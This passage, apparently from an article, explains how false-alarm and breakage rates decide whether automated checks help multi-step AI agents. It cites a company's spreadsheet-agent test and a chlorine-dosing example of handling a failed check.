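A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent does so much harm because correct steps are 19 times as common as wrong ones. The better the agent, the lower the false-alarm rate must be for checking to help. If the agent gets 99 per cent of steps right, checking stops helping at a false-alarm rate of about 1.2 per cent. A rate of 10 per cent would cut its chance of completing ten steps from 90 to 58 per cent.

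Dastidar estimated some of these rates for an AI business analyst made by Leni, the company he runs. After the agent edits a spreadsheet, a separate program recalculates the formulas, and a small model compares the results with the request. On 397 tasks, the check caught 8 of 40 errors, and the agent repaired 6 of those. It flagged none of the 357 correct spreadsheets. A check like this can hardly do harm, but it raised the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points. The company's other additions to the underlying model, such as better prompts, added about 9.5 points. Leni was testing its own product, and Dastidar points out that nobody has independently repeated the test.

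The breakage rate can matter as much as the false-alarm rate. Cuadron and Gupta found a breakage rate of 2 per cent for programming agents. At that rate, the agent in the table would complete ten steps 80 per cent of the time, even with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

An instructor can lower the breakage rate by changing what the agent does after a failed check. An agent that adds chlorine whenever a reading is low could overdose a safe tank if the meter is faulty. If it first takes a second reading with another meter, or reports "unknown" and waits, the false alarm delays the work but doesn't change the water.
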